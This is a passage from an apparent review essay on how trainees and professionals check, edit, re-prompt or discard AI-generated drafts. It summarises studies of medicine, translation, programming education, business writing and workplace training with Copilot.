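The rule also leaves out what the reviewer learns. A partner probably learns very little from checking the hundredth routine memo, but a trainee who compares a draft with the lease learns to read a lease, which may justify a review that saves no time.

### When the AI does better alone

Adding a reviewer can make good work worse. If an AI gives the right answer in 92 of 100 cases, a reviewer with the EduPanel rates corrects about four of the eight wrong answers but spoils about nine of the 92 right ones, leaving roughly 86 right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, this reviewer improves the results only when the AI is wrong more than about 19% of the time, even if the review takes no time or money.

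In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 did alone. The researchers gave 50 physicians, some still in training, difficult written cases to diagnose. All could use conventional reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. Blinded graders gave a median score of 76% to the doctors who had access to GPT-4 and 74% to those who did not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

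The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Written cases, like law exam questions, supply most of the facts, which suits a language model.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, while content-creation tasks had significantly better results and tended to show gains. A likely reason is that a person can add to a text without overruling anything the AI got right.

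Image descriptions are one example of such content. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 staff who make course material accessible to students who can't see it. Each had to describe four figures alone and then four from another paper with ChatGPT-4o. The figures came from research on how people interact with computers, a subject most of the staff knew little about. They used the full 50 minutes without AI, and two didn't finish, but everyone finished within 20 minutes with AI.

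Eleven specialists in the subject then rated a selection of the descriptions without knowing which involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted ones higher on all five qualities, including accuracy (4.27 against 3.73 out of 5) and completeness (4.41 against 3.80). But the staff had done little to improve them. About 65% of their exchanges with ChatGPT asked it to write a description, and fewer than 10% asked it to make one better. One participant said ChatGPT had described some of the images so well that "I did not feel like adding my own stuff".

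Some mistakes therefore stayed in. One description of a classroom plan put a device in the centre of every group of tables, although some devices were at the far end, and did not mention that some groups had more than one. Raees and colleagues did not test descriptions by ChatGPT alone, so the experiment shows that staff with AI did better than staff without it, but not whether they improved on the AI's drafts.

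Reviewers did much more in *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed … Patient Scenarios* (Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 131 fifth-year medical students in Greece to treat one of two simulated heart patients on their phones. A team of five wrote one of the cases. GPT-5 wrote the other, and the two professors on the team reviewed it in two rounds, checking the order of events, the decisions, the answer options and the feedback. They had GPT-5 make every change.

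Students did not know that AI had written one of the cases. They rated GPT-5's case as more realistic (4.11 against 3.81 out of 5) and less mentally demanding (3.03 against 3.67). The authors later estimated that it took half a day to produce, while the other took a weekend day and two afternoons. But a less demanding case isn't necessarily better for training, and nobody tested what the students had learned. The study also had only one case of each kind and no unreviewed version of GPT-5's, so we don't know how much the professors' review contributed.

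A reviewer should be slow to overrule the AI on a hunch when the AI is better at that particular judgement. The reviewer's remaining job is to check the information the AI was given and supply what was missing. For example, a chatbot may apply a lease perfectly to the facts in its prompt, but only the trainee knows that the client mentioned a second letter on the phone. A doctor can notice that the patient has left out a symptom, and a lawyer can confirm that a case exists and that the client can afford the recommended course. In each case, the reviewer has evidence that the AI did not have, which is a much better reason to change an answer than a feeling that it sounds wrong.

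This work may be harder than the work it replaces. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that if AI takes over routine diagnoses, doctors will be left with only the most difficult ones while their expertise fades. They did not test this in an experiment, but it matters particularly for trainees, who normally learn on routine cases.

### Highlighting suspect passages

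Software can try to help reviewers by marking the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights from a model trained to find translation errors, and a third saw highlights on words where the translation system's output was uncertain. A fourth saw close to ideal highlights, on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

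The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed meaning or an altered number. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than translators without highlights. But the highlights made little difference to overall quality and did not consistently save time. Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language, and their speeds varied so much that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

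Most of the translators didn't think the highlights helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest they did. Some found the highlights distracting because they often marked words that were fine. This was true even of the near-ideal highlights, so more accurate software may not be enough to make highlighting popular.

Highlights also changed how people edited. The Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without, while the Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less than those without and concentrated on the highlighted words. Concentrating on those words is efficient if the highlights are right, but if they are wrong it can lead to the omission errors that the breast-screening readers made, because an unmarked passage can seem to have passed a check.

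### A second AI as checker

Highlights can mark only words on the page, so they are little use for finding what is missing. A second AI could in principle do better because it can comment on the whole draft. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. Several general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools then looked for problems.

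The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models caught different errors. A trainee who wants a second opinion will therefore probably get more from another company's model than from asking the same one again.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a research plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. A careful human reviewer might have asked about both, but no system flagged either omission. Litvak also cites a test in which models struggled to identify what was missing from a document even when given the original for comparison.

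Litvak did not measure how many of the model's comments were false alarms, so the results can't go directly into the decision rule. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each. Running the model cost about 30 cents a paper, but if a person needs two minutes to assess each comment, reviewing one paper's comments takes about an hour and 42 minutes. The count of caught errors is also approximate, because another AI decided which comments matched a planted error and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

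Combining reviewers catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. If two reviewers each had the EduPanel rates and made their mistakes independently, together they would flag 69% of the faulty outputs and 19% of the sound ones. This is worthwhile when a missed fault would be very serious and a false alarm takes only a quick search to resolve. It is not worthwhile when the trainee accepts every comment without looking anything up, because each extra reviewer then adds more wrong changes to a sound draft.

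Omissions need a different kind of check. The trainee can list every condition in the lease for deducting the repair cost before reading the AI's draft memo, then tick off the ones the memo includes. Any left unticked are missing from the memo. The list takes time to write, and the trainee may leave something out of it too, but because it comes from the lease, the draft's omissions don't carry over into it.

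## Editing, re-prompting or starting again

A trainee who finds a fault in an AI draft can correct it by hand, ask the AI for another version or discard it. Shakiba and Chaffey's analysis of journals kept by Sydney software engineering students provides the most detailed record of how novices choose.

### What the Sydney students did

The course taught software design more than programming. Students wrote requirements, drew interfaces and built prototypes with tools that need little code. Over ten weeks in 2026, 145 of them logged 962 exchanges with an AI. For each exchange, they recorded the prompt and response and rated the response as perfect, slightly flawed or seriously wrong. Anyone who saw a flaw had to report what they did about it. Shakiba and Chaffey call the resulting 172 reports interventions.

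The two researchers coded each intervention for what prompted it, why the student acted, what the student did and how. Fitness problems prompted 74.4% of interventions and correctness problems 16.9%, with a few cases involving both. In another 15.1%, the researchers could not identify a particular fault in the output from the student's account. Students typically complained that the output was too generic, too complicated or outside the project's scope.

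They could identify the student's main action in 149 cases:

| Action | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the output | 76 | 51.0% | A student deletes three features that the team has no time to build |
| Re-prompted | 42 | 28.2% | A student designing a workflow for a medical device tells the AI more about the device and the task |
| Asked for clarification | 20 | 13.4% | A student asks what a requirement means and leaves it as it is |
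| Rejected the output | 11 | 7.4% | A student discards a screen design that the prototyping tool can't produce |

The medical-device student is real, and the other examples are invented. Most students who asked for clarification wanted to understand the output. Students who edited and those who re-prompted had similar reasons, as both groups mostly wanted the output to fit the project. Nobody scored the results, so we don't know which choice worked better.

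The figures also depend on what students noticed and chose to write down. They rated 82% of the responses as perfect, but some of those probably had errors, since reviewers miss many faults. Novices may notice a feature that doesn't suit their project more easily than a false technical claim, which would make correctness problems look rarer than they were. The journal included questions about interventions only when a student had reported a flaw, so the total of 172 interventions reflects how often students reported flaws and leaves out any changes they made to responses they had rated as perfect.

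Students' complaints also depend on the course. Those who spend a semester on requirements and scope will naturally complain about those topics, while students in a programming course might report many more errors.

Noticing a flaw seems to have made students less sure of their judgement. The same student's confidence in judging an output was about 0.4 points lower, on a five-point scale, when the output seemed slightly flawed than when it seemed perfect. This is reasonable, since finding one fault is grounds to suspect others. But it also means that many students were less confident in their judgement when they had to choose how to respond to a flaw.

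### Good ideas with wrong details

In *How students use generative AI for software testing*, Delft researchers Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2026) watched 12 students write unit tests with help from ChatGPT. They avoided the problem of self-report by recording the students' screens. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The students tested two short text-processing functions and could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.

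Some students used ChatGPT to both devise and write the tests. Others took ideas from it and wrote the code themselves, described a test and had ChatGPT write it, or did everything by hand. Half the students asked for a complete set of tests in one prompt, a quarter built up their tests a few at a time, and the rest switched between the two.

Everyone who asked for a complete set of tests had to correct it by hand. The ideas were generally sound, and most of the corrections were simple, such as changing a wrong expected value. For example, one function returns the character that follows each separator. When the separator was a colon followed by a space, ChatGPT gave the first letter of the next word as the expected value, but the function returns the space. A student who understands the function can correct this in a few seconds and has no reason to throw away the test.

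Editing takes unusually little effort here because the computer runs the test and reports any mismatch, a check that isn't available for a memo. Even in programming, a failed test shows only that the test and the program don't match. The Delft students were testing functions from a well-established library, so the mistake was usually in the test. With new code, a trainee who changes the expected value to match the program's output may be hiding a real bug.

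Ardic and colleagues found no clear difference in quality between the students' approaches, but with only 12 students they could have missed a large one. The students' finished tests caught an average of 89% of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 79% for tests that developers wrote without AI in an earlier study. This is weak evidence that AI helps, because the two studies involved different people and there were only six sets of tests without AI. The students also used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4.

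### "Fix it"

Re-prompting can become a loop when the trainee doesn't know what is wrong. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) asked 37 beginners at the University of Hamburg to find the method in a short program that couldn't handle a missing value, make it crash, and then repair it. The students could use a chatbot running GPT-3.5, and 23 did.

Many of these students pasted in the chatbot's code, got an error, copied the error back into the chat and asked for a new version. Requests for a fix were the most common kind of prompt, partly because two students sent 13 each. Some students wrote little more than "that doesn't work, try again". Students asked the chatbot to explain a wrong answer in only two prompts.

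The loop can also destroy useful evidence. A student who changes one line and runs the program again learns something about that line, but one who replaces the whole solution learns only that the new one fails too. Successive versions of students' code were 82% alike on average when they had not consulted the chatbot between attempts, and 64% alike when they had. After consulting it, more than half the new versions were essentially the chatbot's own code.

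*The Widening Gap* (2024) describes a novice who was stuck in much the same way. The student copied code from ChatGPT, failed to find the fault, then pasted the problem into the chat again and got the same code back. The student compared the two copies carefully, found no difference, and copied the code across again.

The Hamburg results don't show how common the loop is now. Rahe and Maalej designed the exercise to be hard for GPT-3.5, and only 8.8% of its 80 attempts at the first part were correct. A newer model might well have solved it at once, and then the students wouldn't have needed to ask for a fix. The loop can still happen on any task that the current model can't do.

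In a diagnosis, the trainee states what is wrong and how they know. In the café case, "Clause 8 requires written notice, and our client has only telephoned" gives the chatbot a reason to change its answer about the telephone call, whereas "This is wrong, try again" does not. A trainee who can't write a diagnosis should ask the chatbot for an explanation or go back to the lease.

### When to open a new chat

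Even a good correction may not work well late in a long conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in simulated chats, giving them the full instruction either at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. The models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it too much, so they generally didn't recover from a mistake.

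Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models could do these tasks but that communication broke down. In their experiments, adding a program that rewrote the user's messages as explicit, well-organised instructions reduced the loss.

A trainee can do something similar without special software. If a draft is poor because the prompt left out an important fact, it is probably better to open a new chat and put everything into one prompt than to add the fact late in the old chat. The trainee should also look through the old chat for corrections to copy into the new one, which won't include them otherwise.

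Research on programming suggests limiting the number of repairs requested. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) tested 18 models on a standard set of programming problems and found that repeated attempts to repair the same code became less effective. GPT-3.5 had lost 80% of its effectiveness by the second or third attempt. Starting again at a well-chosen point improved the results for most models without using more computing power. *S* (2025) also found that the gains from repeated repair usually levelled off after two or three rounds.

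It therefore seems sensible to stop and think after two failed re-prompts. The number is only a rough guide, because it comes from older models repairing code. A memo might need fewer rounds or more, but a trainee who sets a limit beforehand is less likely to spend an afternoon re-prompting.

Re-prompting is also an imprecise way to correct a single error. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured how well models limited their repairs to the code that needed changing. When models had up to three attempts, they got more programs right, but mainly by changing more of the code. Giving them test results and error messages often made their repairs even less precise.

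This creates extra work for whoever checks the draft. If the trainee changes "fourteen" to "thirty" by hand, the rest of the memo stays as it was when he checked it, but if he asks the chatbot to make the change, he has to check whether anything else has changed. Software that compares two versions makes this easier, but checking still takes longer than typing one word.

### A poor draft or a blank page

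Translators face the choice between editing and starting again every time they receive a machine translation. In terms of time alone, editing is worthwhile when:

c + n·t < w

- c is the time needed to check the draft against the original.
- n is the number of faults to correct.
- t is the average time needed to correct one.
- w is the time needed to write the text from scratch.

Suppose a translator would need 60 minutes to translate a page, 20 minutes to check a machine draft and two minutes to correct each fault. Editing is faster if the draft has fewer than 20 faults. If each fault requires a new sentence and takes five minutes to correct, the limit falls to eight. A wrong term that appears 15 times may count as one fault, because the translator can replace every instance at once.

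The time spent checking is lost if the draft turns out to be hopeless, so it helps to find out early. A trainee can edit one paragraph from the middle of the draft and compare the time it took with the time needed to write a similar paragraph. The middle is a better sample than the opening because AI openings are often better than the rest of the draft.

The formula leaves out faults that the editor doesn't notice. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, provide some evidence on these. They used DeepL, Systran and eTranslation to translate abstracts of research papers from English into French. The papers were about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sixteen NLP experts and four people from the translation field, a group that could include linguists and students as well as translators, edited the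 drafts. The editors did not know which system had produced each draft.

The researchers then scored 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, starting from 100 and subtracting points for each error according to its seriousness. The machine drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' edited versions 77.9 and the experts' 87.2. eTranslation produced the weakest drafts, and the translators' final versions of those drafts were also fairly weak. The weaker drafts did not seem to lower the quality of the experts' versions.

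One reason may be that the experts changed more. Across all the edited abstracts, their changes to eTranslation's drafts amounted to about 24% of the text, compared with 11% for the translators. In the 24 scored abstracts, the experts properly corrected about 72% of the machine's errors and left 19% untouched, while the translators corrected 54% and left 37%. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have been following the usual post-editing rule of making only necessary changes, or may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see the errors.

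Telling trainees to change more would help if the translators could see the errors but held back, but it would mostly produce unnecessary changes if they couldn't see them. The experts also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, so they knew what each sentence was supposed to mean.

The comparison is small, and one of the four translators was responsible for all the most serious errors in the edited texts. Better drafts did not always lead to better final texts. DeepL's drafts scored highest before editing, but after editing, Systran's scored 89.7 and DeepL's 84.5.

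Nobody in the experiment translated from scratch, so it can't show at what point the translators would have done better without a draft. Unguided drafts saved the novice audio describers little time over writing from scratch, so they might have been faster without them if the drafts had been much worse.

Trainees usually resemble the translators more than the experts, because they didn't write the source material and are still learning the subject. They therefore have reason to abandon a poor draft sooner than an expert would. If most sentences need rebuilding, the trainee should close the draft and work from the original documents, because a draft left on screen can still influence the new version through anchoring. The trainee can reopen the draft at the end to check for anything missed.

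### Is it better to rewrite everything?

The results of one large experiment seem to count against putting everything the AI produces into your own words, as some people would do to avoid these decisions. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. Each received an email from an imaginary boss with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with answers to three questions about what had gone wrong, and propose a solution.

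The researchers randomly assigned access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among people who had completed less than half of a degree or similar course after school, and by 0.83 SD among those with more education. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD. An AI model graded the replies, and its marks closely matched those of two human graders on a sample of 117.

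Cruces and colleagues then had a language model classify the chat logs and final replies of the 471 people who had used the assistant. They compared each group with those who put no AI text in their reply:

| Use of AI text in the reply | Share of users | Score compared with using none |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted it as the whole reply | 64% | +1.67 SD |
| Pasted part of it | 28% | +1.56 SD |
| Paraphrased it | 6% | +0.92 SD |
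| Used none | 1–2% | – |

The people who pasted the whole reply therefore scored about 0.75 SD higher than those who paraphrased. But the shares imply that only about 29 people paraphrased and about seven used no AI text. The estimated difference between paraphrasing and using no AI text is not statistically significant.

The researchers did not decide who would paste and who would paraphrase, and they describe the differences as associations. Another possible explanation is how much of the task people asked about. In the chat logs, some people asked the assistant about every part and others about only one or two. This difference alone accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, while the way people used the text accounted for 9%. Someone who asks for a complete reply can paste it, but someone who asks only what the chart means has to write the rest, and may score lower because what they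 write is weak.

The task also suited pasting in the assistant's reply. It was self-contained, so participants had no client history or local knowledge to add. The assistant already had the report, although participants had to tell it what the boss had asked. If its reply was better than most of them could write, rewording it took effort and could easily make it worse.

### A good email and a poor explanation

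The quality of the email did not show how well its author understood the problem. Straight after the task, everyone took a short test without AI. They had to explain the main cause of the problem as if the boss had asked them in person, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material.

Cruces and colleagues grouped participants who had the assistant by whether they had asked for help with more or less of the task than the median participant, and whether they had spent more or less time on it. Scores are in standard deviations, where zero is the average for people with less education and no assistant.

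| | Email | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| More AI help, more time | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More AI help, less time | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less AI help, more time | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less AI help, less time | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help and finished quickly wrote emails as good as those of people who took longer, so a manager who saw only the emails could not have told the two groups apart. But the quicker group did much worse on the test a few minutes later.

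Participants also chose how long to spend. Conscientious people may take longer and remember more, whatever they do with the AI. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures conscientiousness. The randomised comparison is more reassuring about AI use in general. Access to the assistant raised follow-up scores by 0.17 SD among people with less education and made no clear difference to the others.

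Rewording an AI draft might still help a trainee learn, because it forces them to read every sentence. Checking every sentence against the report also forces them to read it all, and is more likely to find errors. The experiment did not compare the two.

### How editing can look better as well

Other studies have linked changing the AI's text to better work. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. Yang and colleagues found that students who modified AI text produced better writing than those who used it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues recorded doctoral students during a 30-minute writing session and found that the weaker performers tended to treat the AI as an extra source of information without revising deeply.

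Better writers may be more likely to edit the AI's text. Suppose a class has equal numbers of strong writers, who always score 8, and weak writers, who always score 5, and that editing makes no difference to scores. If 80% of the strong writers edit and 20% of the weak ones do, the editors will average 7.4 and the others 5.6. Anyone comparing the two groups would see a gap of 1.8 points and might wrongly conclude that editing had caused it.

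Both sets of results could also reflect real effects. Editing helps most when the editor knows something the AI doesn't. Many people doing a self-contained business exercise had little to add, but a student who has spent several weeks on a research paper has read the sources and knows what the teacher asked for, so may have much more to contribute.

Paraphrasing also differs from correcting, although both count as "using your own words". Paraphrasing changes the wording but tries to keep the meaning, including any errors. If the café memo correctly says "thirty days after written notice", a trainee who rewrites this as "a month after she tells the landlord" has introduced two errors. If the memo wrongly says "fourteen days", the trainee needs to correct the number and can leave the rest of the sentence alone.

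A fair test would give everyone the same draft, with known faults, and randomly assign them to submit it unchanged, paraphrase it or correct it against the source documents. Graders would then score accuracy and style separately. Until someone runs such a test, telling people to always rewrite AI drafts themselves is poor advice for improving the work, and telling them to always paste the drafts in is worse advice for anyone who will have to explain the work later.

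What students do also depends on what their course encourages. At Boston University, Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied 50 students who were taught to use AI and allowed to have it write up to half of each paper. The students marked the AI text themselves, and it made up only 8.2% of what they handed in. They had volunteered their papers, so they may have been more careful than their classmates.

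### Matching the response to the fault

When a draft has several faults, it makes sense to check first whether the approach is wrong, since there is no point in editing paragraphs that will be cut. In the café memo, the trainee should check whether the recommendation still holds given the missing written notice before correcting the number of days. If it doesn't, he can write a new outline himself and then decide whether the AI should fill it in.

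When a trainee can't verify a claim, asking the AI for another version of the text provides no new evidence. Suppose the draft says that landlords in the city usually accept notice by telephone. If the trainee asks "Are you sure?", the AI may reply with a more confident sentence or an apology, and neither shows whether the claim is true. Asking for a source helps only if the trainee then opens it and finds the claim there.

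The pairings below combine the evidence with some judgement, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Fault | Best response | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local error, such as a wrong number or term | Correct it by hand | The rest of the draft stays as it was when the trainee checked it | The correction changes the conclusion, or the same error keeps appearing elsewhere |
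| Missing context, such as a fact about the client | Add it by hand if it affects a sentence or two; otherwise put all the facts into one prompt in a new chat | The AI can't use facts it doesn't have, and models handle instructions worse when they arrive in pieces | The new version is still generic, or mentions the fact without changing the advice |
| Wrong approach, such as answering a different question | Write a short outline from the source documents and start again, by hand or in a new chat | Editing tends to keep the old structure, and a long chat tends to keep the old assumptions | The old argument returns, or two new versions fail for the same reason |
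| Unverifiable claim, such as a rule with no source | Look for an independent source; if there is none, remove the claim or tell the supervisor that it is unconfirmed | Asking the AI again produces more text but no independent evidence | The only support is another AI answer, or the conclusion collapses without the claim |

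## Teaching people to use AI: which guidance works

Most of the useful advice on editing and re-prompting would fit on one page, but reading it wouldn't necessarily improve trainees' work. Trials of teaching people to use AI have had mixed results, partly because they measure different outcomes. A lesson can improve people's prompts without improving their work, or make them more confident without making them more accurate. For example, consultants who were given the prompting overview made more coherent brand recommendations but, if anything, fewer correct ones.

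### The Gap Inc. experiment

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of guidance on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, so the experiment compared ways of using AI. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, put the employees into 194 pairs, randomly divided the pairs into two groups, and gave both groups the same two tasks in a single day.

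Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. To discourage generic answers, every item had to include a number or name something specific, such as a dataset. Half the pairs could work however they liked, while the other half had to follow a routine called "Create-Out-Loud", in which they met on a video call, talked the plan through, and asked Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

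The people who had worked freely then received standard training in Copilot's features and basic prompts. Those who had followed the routine received "partnership training", which taught them to treat the AI as a thought partner, or a smart intern who needs context and feedback. They also practised improving an answer over several prompts. Afterwards, everyone worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI at Gap: privacy, jobs and energy use.

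| | Free use, then standard training | Fixed routine, then partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Mean score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Mean length of the plan | 740 words | 454 words |
| People who submitted a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Mean score for the response, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Responses with full marks | 62% | 77% |

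The routine appears to have done a lot of harm, but all the free-use pairs worked in the morning and all the routine pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that afternoon tiredness would have to be about three times as strong as the largest effects in the psychological literature to explain the whole gap in plan scores. Their calculation doesn't cover other ways the afternoon could have differed, such as a slower network or tired trainers.

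Many people also couldn't carry out the routine. Of the 165 who reported what happened, 77 could not meet their partner on a call, 51 met but used Copilot separately, and only 37 used it together as intended. Plans from pairs that couldn't meet averaged 12.3, almost the same as the 12.5 for pairs that followed the routine, while plans from free-use pairs averaged 17.2. Either failed and successful calls happened to lower scores by about the same amount, or something about the afternoon lowered everyone's scores. The groups formed by circumstance, so this is only a hint, but it weakens the case that joint prompting itself lowered the scores.

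The grading adds more doubt, because the AI model that marked the documents, GPT-4o-mini, tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the gap in plan scores from about 5.0 points to 3.3. That adjustment may be too large, since a pair that loses ten minutes to a failed call writes less, and the missing content does make its plan worse. Human graders who marked a sample gave lower scores than the model but ranked the plans in a similar order.

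Unequal dropout probably doesn't explain the lower plan scores. The gap is still 3.3 points under the assumption about missing plans that most favours the routine. Dropout is a much bigger problem for judging the partnership training. Average scores for the individual responses did not clearly differ (p = 0.22). Because 68% of all responses got full marks, the researchers also compared the share with full marks, a measure they chose after seeing the scores. That difference is clearer (p = 0.022), but this comparison includes only people who submitted a response. Of the 194 people assigned to each group, 76 (39%) with standard training and 67 (35%) with partnership training wrote a full-mark response. If the people who gave up in the afternoon would have written weaker responses, the training could look helpful without having improved anybody's work.

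Between the first task and the second, people who had the partnership training also became more interested in experimenting with AI. But the frustrating first task had left them with a lower opinion of AI than the other group had, so they may just have been recovering from it. The experiment gives companies good reason to test a compulsory routine on a few teams first, especially if the routine depends on a working video call, but much weaker reason to buy partnership training.

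### The same chatbot with and without a script

A fixed routine worked much better for students who could follow it alone. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, studied 95 undergraduates at Michigan Technological University who were new to construction management. Everyone read the same introductory slides. Then 33 students went on reviewing the slides, 33 asked a chatbot whatever they liked, and 29 used the same chatbot with a script. The chatbot took its answers from the course materials. For each topic, the script had students ask for five things in order:

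1. A simple explanation of the concept in two or three sentences.
2. Its two or three most important points, in order of importance.
3. A real-world example that includes its key features.
4. A concept that students often confuse with it, and the differences between them.
5. The most important misconception about it, and why it is wrong.

On the test afterwards, the students who reviewed the slides averaged 15.4 out of 27, those who used the chatbot freely averaged 15.7, and those with the script averaged 18.9. Compared with reviewing the slides, free use raised scores by 0.09 SD and the script raised them by 0.86 SD. The clear gain was on three questions that asked for explanations, where the averages were 9.7, 10.5 and 12.4 out of 18, in the same order. The differences on the multiple-choice questions could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

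A larger trial by Franco and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison of AI experiments, found no such benefit. In it, 572 students at Nottingham had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and then practised for about 20 minutes. Those with unrestricted AI later scored 0.04 SD higher than those without AI, and those who also had brief written guidance scored 0.12 SD lower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the guidance may have had no effect.

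The construction trial was small, and its figure of 0.86 SD is compatible with a true effect of about 0.3 to 1.4 SD. Even 0.3 SD is well above the Nottingham result, so some difference between the two trials probably affected their results. The most obvious difference is that the Michigan students had to use their guidance on every topic, whereas the Nottingham students could read theirs without using it.

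The tasks also differed. Learning a language takes practice, and the guided students at Nottingham attempted fewer practice questions. If reading and applying the advice took up some of their 20 minutes, the lost practice time may have cancelled out the benefit. The Michigan script was written to elicit definitions, examples and common confusions, which are useful for a test in which students explain concepts. A script for Esperanto would probably have to make students produce sentences.

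It is less clear why the script worked. Hou and colleagues based it on a theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas for themselves. But their sample prompts have the AI choose the key points, invent the example and correct the misconception. The students may have done better because they read a more complete set of explanations, without thinking any more themselves. Giving another group the chatbot's five answers as a handout would help to show whether reading alone accounts for the improvement.

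Dropout may also have made the script look slightly more effective than it was. The researchers removed students with incomplete answers, 8 of 37 in the script group and 4 of 37 in the free-use group. If the students who didn't finish were less diligent, removing them would raise the script group's average. We also can't tell from the trial whether students would later use the five prompts on their own.

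### Lessons in writing prompts

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tried to teach a lasting habit. They randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to four lessons on asking AI for help with learning instead of the answer. By their standard, a student writing a good prompt tells the AI to act as a tutor, states their level, describes the problem and what they don't understand, limits what the AI may reveal, and asks for a particular kind of teaching, such as hints. At the start, the 431 students who finished the study earned about 24% of the available marks.

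| Lesson | Median time | Gain straight after | Gain six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 71% |
| Choosing each part of a prompt from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69% |
| Choosing and then writing each part, with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71% |

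Reading comics for three minutes produced about three-quarters of the immediate gain from the longest lesson. The extra practice in the longest lesson seems to have helped later, when students wrote a prompt on paper, without AI, during the final exam. Even so, much of the gain had faded by then. For example, students who had read the comics had mostly stopped giving the AI a role.

Higher prompt scores did not lead to clearly better exam results. The differences in exam marks between the groups could be due to chance, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. We also do not know whether the higher-scoring prompts were more useful, because the graders checked whether each prompt contained the six parts and did not look at what an AI would have replied. A student could score full marks for a prompt that worked no better than a plain question.

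The effect of the one-minute reminder is hard to judge because every group had some instruction. The students took the first test in week 1 and the lesson in week 8, so the 8-point improvement with the reminder might have come from seven weeks of programming. The much larger differences between the lessons are more convincing, because all four groups had the same seven weeks.

Students' confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale after the three fuller lessons and by 0.17 after the reminder. They gave their before and after ratings at the same time, so some may have remembered being less confident than they were. Still, students whose prompts improved more tended to gain more confidence, and those whose confidence grew faster than their skill did no worse in the exam.

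A much longer lesson had little visible effect on professionals' work. Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop in April 2024. The journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to write one social media post about a medical paper before the workshop and another afterwards. Half wrote first about a paper on psychiatric hospitalisation and half about one on gun violence. Experts scored the posts without knowing which came after the training, taking off points for errors and adding points for depth.

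| | Post on hospitalisation | Post on gun violence |
|---|---|---|
| Began with hospitalisation | −1.31 (before training) | −0.62 (after training) |
| Began with gun violence | −0.69 (after training) | 0.13 (before training) |

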